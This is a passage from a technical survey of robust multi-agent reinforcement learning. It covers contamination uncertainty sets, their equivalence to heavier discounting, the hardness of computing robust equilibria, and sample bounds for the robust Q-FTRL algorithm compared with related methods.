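In an episodic game, $H$ backward steps give the exact robust value. A game without a last step needs a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, and its robust value is a fixed point of

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)} \Big[ r_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma(1-R)\,[P^0 V](s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma R \min_{s'} V(s') \Big].$$

Take two value functions $V$ and $W$ whose largest difference in any state is $\|V-W\|_\infty$. Their averages under $P^0$ differ by at most this amount. So do their minima, since at the state where $W$ is smallest, $V$ is at most $\|V-W\|_\infty$ larger, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Hence

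$$\|\mathcal{T}V - \mathcal{T}W\|_\infty \le \gamma(1-R)\,\|V-W\|_\infty + \gamma R\,\|V-W\|_\infty = \gamma\,\|V-W\|_\infty.$$

The operator is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly to any starting guess converges to that point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds cut the initial error by a factor of 100.

The same holds if one agent always takes its best action while the others keep their policies fixed, and for the equilibrium value of a two-player zero-sum game. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) turns this into a stopping rule for zero-sum games. If one more update would change the value estimate by at most $\delta$, the policies that solve the resulting one-step games are within $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\delta$ of equilibrium, or $18\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. The paper also shows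 that a faster variant from 1991 can loop forever in small games, despite a published proof that it converges.

In general-sum games, an update that solves for an equilibrium at each state need not be a contraction, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues need extra conditions to prove that their Q-learning algorithm converges. In large state spaces, a learner usually fits the updated values to a simpler function after each round. Li and colleagues note that this step can also destroy the contraction, so the iteration may diverge even with linear functions.

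### What the robust value guarantees, and its price

By definition, if all agents follow $\pi$ in any environment in the set, each gets at least its robust value. This holds even if the adversary changes its choices during the episode in response to what it sees, because the backward induction only requires each one-step distribution to lie in the set. The guarantee does not apply if other agents deviate from $\pi$.

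The price is the difference between a policy's nominal value and its robust value. Subtract the robust Bellman equation from the ordinary one. At step $h$, the difference is the average over joint actions of

$$\big[P^0_h\big(V^{\pi,0}_{i,h+1} - V^{\pi,R}_{i,h+1}\big)\big] + R\,\big( [P^0_h V^{\pi,R}_{i,h+1}] - \min_{s'} V^{\pi,R}_{i,h+1}(s') \big).$$

The first term passes on the difference from later steps. The second adds at most $R(H-h)$, since with rewards between 0 and 1 the values at step $h+1$ lie between 0 and $H-h$. Adding up the steps gives

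$$V^{\pi,0}_{i,1}(s) - V^{\pi,R}_{i,1}(s) \le R\,\big[(H-1) + (H-2) + \dots + 1\big] = \frac{R\,H(H-1)}{2}.$$

This is 4.5 for ten steps and $R = 0.1$, out of a possible total reward of 10. The bound is loose when $RH$ is large, because robust values at one step can differ between states by at most $1/R$. Whatever the starting state, the adversary's share ends up in the same place, so the effect of a better start fades. Replacing the range $H-h$ by $\frac{1-(1-R)^{H-h}}{R}$ sharpens the bound to

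$$H - \frac{1-(1-R)^H}{R},$$

which is 3.49 here. The ten-step game attains it exactly, since its value falls from 10 to 6.51. For $R = 0.01$ the two bounds nearly agree, at 0.45 and 0.44.

The first bound also limits the equilibrium gap in the environment the agents face. Suppose that no agent can raise its robust value by changing its policy alone, and let $P$ be any law in the set. A deviation is worth at most $RH(H-1)/2$ more under $P$ than in its own worst case. That worst case is no better than the agent's current robust value, and the agent's current policy is worth at least that value under $P$. So no agent can gain more than $RH(H-1)/2$ by deviating. For an ordinary equilibrium of the nominal game, the same reasoning gives twice this bound.

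In the two-player example, the gap is at most 0.1 when $R = 0.1$. If the adversary lowers the chance of the good state after (bottom, right) from 0.6 to 0.54 and changes nothing else, the row player gets about 0.455 from the equilibrium mixes and could get 0.48 by switching to top, a gap of about 0.025.

### Robust equilibria as impatient equilibria

The robust equilibrium gap uses robust values in place of ordinary ones:

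$$\mathrm{Gap}^R(\pi) = \max_i \big[ V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i},R}_{i,1}(s_1) - V^{\pi,R}_{i,1}(s_1) \big],$$

where the first term is agent $i$'s best-response value in the worst case. A robust Nash equilibrium and a robust CCE satisfy the earlier definitions with this gap in place of the ordinary one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists in discounted games with finitely many states and actions and compact sets of possible rewards and laws.

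In the closed form for the $R$-set, the term $R \min V$ does not depend on the current state or joint action, so it adds the same number to every entry of an agent's payoff table and cannot affect which action the agent prefers. Dropping it leaves the nominal game with the future weighted by $1-R$.

For a single agent, *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2022) proves that the best robust policy under an $R$-set is the best ordinary policy with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ instead of $\gamma$. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the same discount factor in a model with a failure state of value zero.

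The extension to several agents takes a short derivation. Let $W^{\pi}_{i,h}$ be agent $i$'s value in the reweighted game:

$$W^{\pi}_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s)} \big[ r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + (1-R)\,[P^0_h W^{\pi}_{i,h+1}](s,\mathbf{a}) \big].$$

Working backwards through the robust Bellman equation gives

$$V^{\pi,R}_{i,h}(s) = W^{\pi}_{i,h}(s) + R \sum_{t=h+1}^{H} \min_{s'} W^{\pi}_{i,t}(s').$$

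Against fixed opponents, one policy maximises $W_{i,t}$ in every state and at every step, so it maximises every term on the right. A product policy is therefore a robust Nash equilibrium from every state and step exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the reweighted game from every state and step. The condition must cover every state and step because bad play in a state that $P^0$ never reaches does not lower returns in the reweighted game, but the adversary can send the agents there.

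The robust CCEs are exactly the CCEs of the reweighted game if the condition applies to each one-step game separately, with later play held fixed. If a deviation may change the whole policy, a CCE of the reweighted game from every state and step is still a robust CCE, but the converse can fail. This is because an agent in a CCE may do strictly better than it could by deviating. In the robust game, that advantage in the worst state at a later step can offset a loss at the current step, even if that state has no effect in the reweighted game.

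In the two-player example with $R = 0.1$, the bad state is worth 0 to the row player, whose robust payoffs are therefore 0.9 times the original ones.

| Row player's robust payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Bottom | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The equilibrium mixed strategies stay at (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.7), but the value falls from 0.48 in the nominal game to 0.432 in the robust game. If the row player had a third action, stop, which gave an immediate reward of 0.45 and led to the bad state, it would play on in the nominal game but stop in the robust game. It would also stop in the nominal game if it valued the next step's rewards at 90% of immediate ones.

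Protecting against the $R$-set is therefore equivalent to discounting future rewards more heavily. Suppose a robot can walk beside a cliff or well away from it, and that under $P^0$ it never falls on either path. The $R$-set allows the same probability of falling on both paths, so a robust robot has no more reason to avoid the cliff than a non-robust robot with a lower discount factor. Wang, Ho and Petrik regard the equivalence as a sign of the set's "limited applicability".

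### Where the equivalence breaks

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one will choose differently when uncertainty differs between actions. Every action in the $R$-set carries the same uncertainty, but several natural changes to the set would change that.

One option is to limit where the adversary can send the agents. If it can reach only the states in a set $N(s,\mathbf{a})$, the last term of the closed form becomes $R \min_{s' \in N(s,\mathbf{a})} V(s')$ and varies with the joint action, so the robot has a reason to avoid the cliff. In an extreme version of the two-player example, the adversary can interfere only after the row player chooses bottom. The row player's robust payoffs are then 0.9 and 0.3 for top, and 0.18 and 0.54 for bottom, and the equilibrium mixes move to (0.375, 0.625) and (0.25, 0.75). *Robust Optimization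 in Stochastic Games* (2026) considers small changes to the transition law that add no new reachable states, and poses an open question about finding strategies that remain approximately optimal under them.

The agents may also have different contamination levels, as *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) allows. Agent $i$ weights the future by $1-R_i$, so the Nash equilibria are those of a nominal game in which some agents are more patient than others. In the example, all rewards come at the second step, so changing a player's patience only rescales its payoffs and does not change the equilibrium mixed strategies. These strategies can change if there are rewards at both steps.

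Other papers measure departures from $P^0$ by a distance. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) lists balls in total variation, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and $\chi^2$ divergence. A total-variation ball of radius $R$ lets the adversary move up to $R$ of the probability between next states, as in total-variation contamination of data. It therefore contains the $R$-set. A radius of 0.1 lowers all four chances in the example by 0.1 and leaves the mixes unchanged. With a radius of 0.3, the chance of 0.2 after (bottom, left) can fall by only 0.2, and the mixes change.

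| What the adversary may do | Row player's mix | Column player's mix | Row player's robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.48 |
| $R$-set, $R = 0.1$ | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.432 |
| $R = 0.1$, only after bottom | (0.375, 0.625) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.45 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.38 |
| $R$-set, $R = 0.3$ | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.336 |
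| Total variation, radius 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.20 |

For a KL ball of radius $\kappa$, Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use the dual form

$$\inf_{P} \mathbb{E}_{P}[V] = \sup_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ -\tfrac{1}{\lambda} \ln \mathbb{E}_{P^0}\big[e^{-\lambda V}\big] - \tfrac{\kappa}{\lambda} \Big\}.$$

The worst-case distribution multiplies each nominal probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-\lambda V(s')}$, which makes low-value next states more likely but gives no probability to states that had none. For a small radius, the expected value falls by about $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ times the standard deviation of the next state's value, so an action whose next state is certain loses nothing. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.3 for (top, left) and 0.49 for (bottom, right), so (top, left) loses about 60% as much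 as (bottom, right). With the $R$-set, (top, left) loses more, 0.09 compared with 0.06 for (bottom, right).

### Why computing a robust equilibrium can be hard

Two-player zero-sum games are normally the easy case because linear programming solves each one-step game, but uncertainty can make them hard. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves that when transitions are uncertain, finding a robust Nash equilibrium that holds from every state and step is PPAD-hard in these games. This is true with only two states and two steps, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular over states and joint actions. When rewards are uncertain, the problem is PPAD-hard with only one state and one step.

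A two-step game shows why robust zero-sum games are hard to solve. Let the good state be worth 1 to the row player and −1 to the column player, and the bad state 0 to both. After the joint action $(a,b)$, the adversary can set the chance of the good state anywhere between $l(a,b)$ and $u(a,b)$. The row player's worst case is $l$ and the column player's is $u$, so their robust payoffs are $l(a,b)$ and $-u(a,b)$. If the width of the interval can vary freely between joint actions, these can be any two payoff tables, up to rescaling and added constants. Robust zero-sum games can therefore reproduce any two-player general-sum game, which makes them PPAD-hard to solve. McMahan and colleagues' proof for uncertain rewards uses the same idea.

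With an $R$-set, the chance of the good state lies between $(1-R)p$ and $(1-R)p + R$, where $p$ is its nominal chance. This interval has width $R$ in every cell. The row player's robust payoff is $(1-R)p$ and the column player's is $-(1-R)p - R$. These payoffs sum to $-R$ in every cell, so the game is still constant-sum and linear programming can still solve it.

Longer games behave in the same way. If the two players' robust values at step $h+1$ sum to a constant over all states, then in each one-step game at step $h$ their payoffs sum to that constant minus

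$$R \big( \max_{s'} V_{1,h+1}(s') - \min_{s'} V_{1,h+1}(s') \big).$$

This correction does not depend on the current state or joint action, so one can solve the game backwards from the last step, using one linear program per state at each step.

The $R$-set avoids the hardness only when both players have the same $R$. Suppose the row player's level is $R_1$ and the column player's is $R_2$, and the first step of the two-step game also pays $r(a,b)$ to the row player and $-r(a,b)$ to the column player. Apart from constants, the robust payoffs are $r + (1-R_1)p$ and $-r - (1-R_2)p$, which add up to $(R_2-R_1)p$. If $R_1 \neq R_2$, a suitable choice of the tables $r$ and $p$ reproduces any pair of payoff tables up to rescaling and constants, so the hardness returns.

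In general-sum games, Nash equilibria are already hard to find at $R = 0$, so a common $R$ does not make them easy to find. A robust CCE is still easy to compute when $P^0$ is known and the joint actions are few enough to list. One finds a CCE of each one-step game, again working backwards.

### Robustness as regularisation

Regularisation means adding a penalty to an objective, often to keep a policy from becoming too extreme. McMahan and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to robustness in a precise sense. Their tool is the support function of a set $\mathcal{C}$, $\sigma_{\mathcal{C}}(y) = \sup_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \langle x, y \rangle$. In a one-step game with two players, let $r_i$ be player $i$'s nominal payoff matrix and $\mathcal{R}_i$ the set of changes the adversary may make to it. The worst-case payoff is

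$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{R}_i} \pi_i^{\top} (r_i + \Delta)\, \pi_{-i} = \pi_i^{\top} r_i\, \pi_{-i} - \sigma_{\mathcal{R}_i}\big(-\pi_i \pi_{-i}^{\top}\big).$$

The last term depends only on the policies, so we can treat it as a penalty. The robust Nash equilibria of the original game are the ordinary Nash equilibria of the game with this penalty. McMahan and colleagues extend the result to Markov games by backward induction, and to uncertain transitions by letting the penalty also depend on the values of later states.

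The penalty depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. For one family of norm balls of radius $\beta$ around the nominal transition law, the penalty is $\beta \|V\|_p \|\pi\|_q$. If $q > 1$, $\|\pi\|_q$ is smallest when the joint policy is uniform, so this penalty favours randomising. For the $R$-set, the penalty is $R$ times the amount by which the expected value of the next state exceeds the lowest value. This penalty is linear in the joint policy, so it does not favour randomising.

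The equivalence also holds in the other direction, from penalties to sets. Many learning algorithms use an entropy bonus to encourage random play, and McMahan and colleagues show that the resulting equilibria are robust to a certain set of reward changes. However, this set depends on the policy, so the equivalence alone does not give a guarantee over a set of environments fixed in advance.

McMahan and colleagues also use the penalty form to find tractable cases. With uncertain rewards, a two-player zero-sum game remains solvable in polynomial time if the penalty splits into a strongly convex, efficiently computable part for each player. In their hard instances, the penalty contains a product of the two policies.

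### Is the set too pessimistic?

The main objection to the $R$-set is that it lets the adversary send the agents anywhere. For example, it could move a delivery robot from one city to another. A KL ball of any finite radius rules this out, since moving even a little probability to a state that was impossible under $P^0$ makes the divergence infinite. Kim and Sreenath make a related point about algorithms that replace the average value over $m$ sampled next states with the lowest. This puts all the weight on one of $m$ equally likely outcomes, which requires a KL divergence of $\ln m$, about 2.3 for ten samples, and may be far outside the set the designer intended. More generally, they warn that guarding against every possible model produces overly cautious policies.

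Under the $R$-set, however, the pessimism affects values much more than choices. If we add to the two-player example a third state that $P^0$ never reaches and where the row player loses 10, the game's robust value at $R = 0.1$ drops from 0.432 to −0.568, but the equilibrium mix of top and bottom stays the same. The value of the stop action drops by the same amount, from 0.45 to −0.55, so stopping is still slightly better than playing on. The drop changes only comparisons with options outside the game, so a player who could decline to take part for a sure payoff of 0 would now do so. The robust value is therefore a poor guide to whether to deploy the agents, unless jumps to the worst state are a real possibility.

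Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, defend the set as a model of an environment where arbitrary disturbances can occur with a small probability. This fits faults whose consequences nobody can list in advance. They also note that standard inequalities connect the set to total-variation, KL and Hellinger sets. The set also requires little computation, because one minimum over the states serves for all joint actions at a step. A total-variation ball needs a separate optimisation for each state and joint action, and McMahan and colleagues put each optimisation at order $S \log S$ operations.

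The designer can also choose a smaller $R$, which reduces the value lost to robustness roughly in proportion while $RH$ is small. $R$ should reflect how often the environment may depart from the nominal model. Scarce or corrupted data call for separate caution.

Rectangularity adds pessimism of its own. Over ten steps with $R = 0.1$, the adversary gets nine chances to interfere before the last reward, and the probability that it takes effect at least once is about 61%. If faults occur at most once per episode, the true worst case is much milder, as the 9.1 in the ten-step game shows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) surveys non-rectangular sets, including "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how often the law may depart from its nominal form. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the main challenge of robust optimisation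 as choosing a set that is tractable but not overly conservative. The $R$-set is tractable enough to solve for several agents at once, but it cannot make them avoid one danger more than another.

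## Policy optimisation against worst-case transitions with a simulator

If the agents know $P^0$ and can list every joint action, they can compute a robust equilibrium by backward induction with the closed-form operator. Agents that can only query a simulator of $P^0$ have to estimate the averages $[P^0_h V]$ from samples, and there may be too many joint actions to sample each one. Jiao and Li address both problems for the $R$-set with the robust Q-FTRL algorithm. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", a family of low-regret methods that includes exponential weights.

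### Robust Q-FTRL step by step

The algorithm begins at step $H$ and finishes each step before it turns to the one before. At step $h$ it therefore already has an estimate $\hat V_{i,h+1}$ of each agent's robust value at the next step, with $\hat V_{i,H+1} = 0$. Every agent starts from the uniform policy in every state, and $T$ rounds follow. Round $t$ has four parts:

1. For each agent $i$, state $s$ and own action $a_i$, draw an action for every other agent from its current policy. Send the joint action to the simulator, which returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$.
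2. Form the robust target $q_i^t(s,a_i) = r + (1-R)\,\hat V_{i,h+1}(s') + R \min \hat V_{i,h+1}$.
3. Average it into the Q estimate: $Q_i^t = (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_i^{t-1} + \alpha_t\, q_i^t$.
4. Update the policy by exponential weights: $\pi_i^{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta_{t+1} Q_i^t(s,a)}$.

The averaging rate $\alpha_t$ falls roughly as $(\log T)/t$, so recent rounds count for more than early ones. The step size is $\beta_t = \sqrt{\log T / (\alpha_t H_R)}$, where $H_R = \min\{H, 1/R\}$ is the effective horizon. The designer must therefore choose $R$ in advance.

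In the two-player example with $R = 0.1$, suppose the second-step values are already exact. When the row player tries top, the algorithm draws left or right for the column player and queries the simulator. The row player's target is 0.9 if the simulator returns the good state and 0 if it returns the bad one. The column player's worst next state is the good one, so its targets are −1 for the good state and −0.1 for the bad one. While both players still choose actions uniformly, the row player's targets average 0.54 for top and 0.36 for bottom, which match the row averages in the robust payoff table. The term $R \min \hat V_{i,h+1}$ cancels in the exponential weights and affects only the value estimates.

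After the last round, round $t$ has weight $w_t = \alpha_t \prod_{j>t} (1-\alpha_j)$ in the average. These weights add up to 1, and the first half of the rounds gets almost none of the total. The output policy is the mixture

$$\hat\pi_h(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \prod_{i} \pi_{i,h}^t(a_i \mid s).$$

To play it, the agents use a shared random signal at each step to pick round $t$ with probability $w_t$, and each agent then follows its own policy from that round. Learning takes $S \sum_i A_i$ queries per round, or $THS\sum_i A_i$ in total.

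### An optimistic estimate of a worst case

Before moving to step $h-1$, the algorithm computes

$$\hat V_{i,h}(s) = \min\Big\{ \sum_t w_t \sum_{a} \pi_{i,h}^t(a \mid s)\, q_i^t(s,a) + b_{i,h}(s),\; H-h+1 \Big\}.$$

The bonus $b_{i,h}$ is

$$b_{i,h}(s) = c\,\sqrt{\frac{L^3}{T H_R}}\; \sum_t w_t \big[ \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_i^t}(q_i^t(s,\cdot)) + H_R \big],$$

where $c$ is a constant and $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The variance measures how much the targets differ between the agent's own actions, weighted by its current policy.

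Adding a bonus is consistent with guarding against the worst case, because the bonus accounts for error in the learning itself. The term $R \min \hat V$ already accounts for the adversary, whose power $R$ fixes. Proving that the equilibrium gap is small requires an upper bound on the value of an agent's best deviation, where that value is itself a worst case over the $R$-set. An estimate that was too low could hide a profitable deviation. The simulator already supplies data on every state and own action, so the bonus is not there to encourage exploration.

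Its size comes from a regret bound. In any state, the best fixed action beats the agent's average result by at most a constant times

$$\sum_t w_t\, \alpha_t \beta_t\, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_i^t}(q_i^t) + \frac{\ln A_i}{\beta_{T+1}},$$

apart from negligible terms. With the step sizes above, these two terms have the same form as the two terms of the bonus, so a large enough $c$ covers them. Backward induction does the rest. If $\hat V_{i,h+1}$ is at least as high as the best deviation's value at step $h+1$, using it in the robust target can only raise the target, because a higher value function also has a higher minimum.

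### The proof in four parts

The proof compares the true robust game with an empirical one, in which the sampled rewards and next states replace their expectations. Write $\bar V$ for robust values in the empirical game, and $\dagger$ for agent $i$'s best response to the other agents' part of $\hat\pi$ in the true game. The agent's possible gain then splits into

$$V^{\dagger} - V^{\hat\pi} = \big(V^{\dagger} - \bar V^{\dagger}\big) + \big(\bar V^{\dagger} - \hat V\big) + \big(\hat V - \bar V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\bar V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

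The first and last differences are sampling errors. The policies in each round depend on earlier samples, so the rounds are not independent. But each new error has mean zero given the past, so Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound for such sequences, applies. The second difference is at most zero because of the bonus. The third is the error the bonus introduces, summed over the remaining steps. Every difference except the second is at most a constant times $H\sqrt{H_R L^3/T}$. Setting this equal to $\eta$ gives $T$ of order $H^2 H_R L^3/\eta^2$.

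The effective horizon enters in two places. First, it limits how much values can differ between states. As in the bound on the price of robustness, true robust values at the same step differ by at most $H_R$, and Jiao and Li show that the estimates $\hat V$, which include bonuses, differ by at most $3H_R$. Only these differences create sampling noise, because adding the same constant to every value leaves the noise unchanged.

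Second, it limits the total noise over an episode. The variance of one target can be of order $H_R^2$, which would give $H H_R^2$ over $H$ steps. The proof does better by bounding the variance at step $h$ by

$$[P_h \tilde V_{h+1}^2] - \tilde V_h^2 + O(H_R),$$

where $\tilde V$ is the value minus its minimum over states and $P_h$ is the worst-case law. Along an episode, the squared terms from neighbouring steps cancel, which leaves a total of order $H H_R$. For $H = 100$ and $R = 0.1$, this replaces 10,000 by 1,000.

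### How many samples it takes

Multiplying $T$ by the $HS\sum_i A_i$ queries per set of rounds gives Jiao and Li's main theorem. For any $R < 1$ and any target accuracy $\eta$ up to $H$, the output is an $\eta$-approximate robust CCE with high probability after a number of samples of order

$$\frac{H^3 S \sum_i A_i}{\eta^2} \min\Big\{H, \frac{1}{R}\Big\},$$

ignoring logarithms. For $R \le 1/H$ this equals the order for ordinary Markov games.

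The matching lower bound has $\max_i A_i$ in place of $\sum_i A_i$. With fewer samples than this bound, there is a game in which any learner misses the target with probability at least one quarter. Only one agent's choices matter in these hard games. In a state without reward, one of two actions leads to a rewarding state with probability $p$, of order $1/H_R$, and the other with probability $p - \Delta$. A stay in the rewarding state earns about $H_R$ before the adversary or the end of the episode cuts it short. An agent that always chooses the wrong action therefore loses about $H H_R \Delta$ in reward, which is $\eta$ when $\Delta$ is about $\eta/(H H_R)$. Telling the two actions apart takes about $p/\Delta^2$ samples, which is about $H^2 H_R/\eta^2$ for this $\Delta$.

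The lower bound assumes equally many samples for every state and action, as in robust Q-FTRL. The factor $S \max_i A_i$ comes from this assumption, because the choice of action matters in only one state of the hard games. A learner that could concentrate its samples on that state would need far fewer. The factor would probably apply to such learners too if every state had a good action that was hard to find. The sum in the upper bound is at most $m$ times the maximum in the lower bound, so the algorithm is optimal up to logarithmic factors when the number of agents $m$ is fixed.

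Both bounds fall as $R$ rises above $1/H$. With $H = 100$, the last factor is 100 for $R$ up to 0.01, 10 for $R = 0.1$ and 2 for $R = 0.5$. More contamination makes the learning problem easier because the future then depends less on what the agents do. At $R = 0.5$, a reward five steps away counts about 3% as much as an immediate one, so even large errors about how to reach it matter little.

For two-player zero-sum games, Jiao and Li let each player average its own policies separately and state the same sample bound for a robust Nash equilibrium. Their proof treats one player's robust value as minus the other's, which generally fails for $R > 0$. In the example with $R = 0.1$, the two values are 0.432 and −0.532. The result can probably be rescued through the reweighted game, in which the future counts for $1-R$ as much, because that game is exactly zero-sum. Let $g_h$ be the largest equilibrium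 gap of a policy in the reweighted game from any state at step $h$. The formula connecting the two games then gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}^R(\pi) \le g_1 + R\,(g_2 + \dots + g_H).$$

In the reweighted game, errors from later steps also shrink by a factor of $1-R$ per step, so the same proof should show that each $g_h$ is of order $H_R\sqrt{H_R L^3/T}$. The right-hand side is then at most $(1+RH)H_R\sqrt{H_R L^3/T}$, and since $(1+RH)H_R \le 2H$, the order of the bound does not change. The inequality also extends the equivalence between the two games to approximate equilibria, so any ordinary algorithm can be used if its gap in the reweighted game is small from every state and step.

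### Sums and products of action counts

Earlier sample bounds for robust games mostly grew with the number of joint actions. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, use total-variation balls whose radius $\sigma_i$ may differ between agents. Their algorithm, DR-NVI, queries the simulator equally often for every joint action, estimates the nominal law from the counts, and solves for an equilibrium in each state by backward induction. It can find a robust Nash equilibrium as well as a CCE, although computing the Nash equilibrium may be intractable. When all agents have the same radius, its sample bound is Jiao and Li's with $\prod_i A_i$ in place of $\sum_i A_i$ and $\sigma$ in place of $R$.

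With five agents and five actions each, the sum of the action counts is 25 and their product is 3,125, so the bound for robust Q-FTRL is 125 times smaller.

The saving depends on the shape of the $R$-set. Its worst-case value is linear in the nominal law, so the target from a single sampled next state is correct on average, even when the other agents' actions are also random draws. Single-sample targets are too high on average for a total-variation ball. Around one observed next state $s'$, a ball of radius $\sigma$ has worst-case value $(1-\sigma)V(s') + \sigma \min V$, and averaging this over next states gives the value for an $R$-set with $R = \sigma$. After (bottom, right) with $\sigma = 0.1$, these targets would average 0.54, but the true worst case is 0.50. A learner therefore needs a batch of samples to estimate how much probability the adversary can move.

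Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to replace the product with a sum, but they also changed the uncertainty set. They average the nominal law over the other agents' policies, then draw the total-variation ball around the average. They justify this order with behavioural economics, arguing that people respond to the combined uncertainty about others. In the example, suppose the column player mixes evenly, the radius is 0.3 and the row player chooses bottom. The usual order gives worst-case chances of the good state of 0 against left and 0.3 against right, which average 0.15. Averaging first gives a chance of 0.4, which the adversary lowers to 0.1. The order makes no difference for the $R$-set.

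*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives a sample bound that depends on the largest action count instead of the product of all the players' action counts. The bound applies to ordinary total-variation sets, with a separate ball for each joint action. In each round, all the players share one batch of samples. The bound grows as $1/\eta^4$, so halving $\eta$ multiplies it by 16, compared with 4 for robust Q-FTRL.

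*Decentralized Robust V-learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) finds a robust correlated equilibrium. *Double Pessimism Is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) finds a robust Nash equilibrium from a recorded dataset. The table gives their bounds as Jiao and Li report them, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal transition probability.

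| Result | Uncertainty set | Level of contamination | Order of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | One per joint action | $R \le \eta/(SH^2)$ | $H^6 S \max_i A_i^2/\eta^2$ |
| Ma and colleagues | One per joint action | $R \le p_{\min}/H$ | $H^6 S \max_i A_i^2/(\eta^2 p_{\min}^2)$ |
| Blanchet and colleagues | Total variation or KL, one per joint action | $0 \le R \le 1$ | $H^4 S^3 \prod_i A_i^2/\eta^2$ |
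| Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | Total variation, one per joint action | $0 < \sigma \le 1$ | $H^3 S \prod_i A_i \min\{H,1/\sigma\}/\eta^2$ |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Total variation, after averaging over the other agents | $0 < \sigma \le 1$ | $H^6 S \sum_i A_i \min\{H,1/\sigma\}/\eta^4$ |
| Jiao and Li | $R$-set, one per joint action | $0 \le R < 1$ | $H^3 S \sum_i A_i \min\{H,1/R\}/\eta^2$ |

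These numbers cannot be strictly ranked, because the results use different uncertainty sets and equilibria. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues give Blanchet and colleagues' result as $H^4 S^4 \prod_i A_i^3/\eta^2$ simulator samples, but the conversion from recorded data is uncertain. Both results by Shi and co-authors require $\eta$ to be at most about $\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\sigma\}}$, whereas Jiao and Li's holds for every $\eta$ up to $H$.

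The first range for Ma and colleagues allows too little contamination for robustness to matter much. With 100 states, ten steps and $\eta = 1$, $R$ can be at most 0.0001. Contamination that small lowers any policy's value by at most $RH(H-1)/2$, which is less than $\eta/(2S)$, so an ordinary equilibrium with gap $\eta$ is already a robust one with almost the same gap. Their second range can allow more contamination, but it needs many samples if some transitions are rare.

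### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) avoids this with linear function approximation. Each agent has a known $d$-dimensional feature vector for each pair of a state and one of its own actions. The nominal next-state distribution and the expected reward, both averaged over the other agents' policies, are linear in this vector. As in Shi, Gai and colleagues' work, the uncertainty sets are total-variation balls around the averaged distribution. The distributions inside these balls need not be linear in the feature vector.

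The algorithm first picks at most $d(d+1)/2$ state-action pairs whose features represent all the others well. In every round it queries the simulator only at these pairs and fits the transition law by ridge regression. It then runs exponential weights with a bonus, much as in robust Q-FTRL. Each of the $H$ steps takes about $H^4/\eta^2$ rounds with $H^4 d^3/\eta^2$ samples per round, or about $H^9 d^3/\eta^4$ samples in total across all steps. The large batches are necessary because the worst-case value is not linear in the estimated law, so the errors of different rounds do not cancel.

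The bound contains neither the number of states nor the number of joint actions, but it is still large. With $d = 10$, $H = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, it is $10^{12}$ before constants and logarithms. In a small game with a separate feature for each state and action, $d$ is $S \max_i A_i$, so the bound grows with the cube of both factors. A more efficient method may exist for the $R$-set, since the reweighted game is still linear and ordinary algorithms for linear Markov games should apply to it.

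### Gradient methods

Robust Q-FTRL optimises the policies at one step while those at later steps stay fixed. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy in all states and steps together, in the direction that raises its value. With worst-case transitions, they usually need two loops. The inner loop searches for transition probabilities that lower the current policy's value, and the outer loop improves the policy against them.

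Strong convergence results exist for a single agent. Wang and Zou's *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* treats the $R$-set. According to *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022), their method converges to the global optimum in the limit when it adjusts the action probabilities directly. The $R$-set is an easy case, however, because it only lowers the discount factor. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* covers any compact uncertainty set and does not require solving the inner problem exactly. An earlier mirror-descent method needed both a rectangular set and the exact robust Q function at every iteration.

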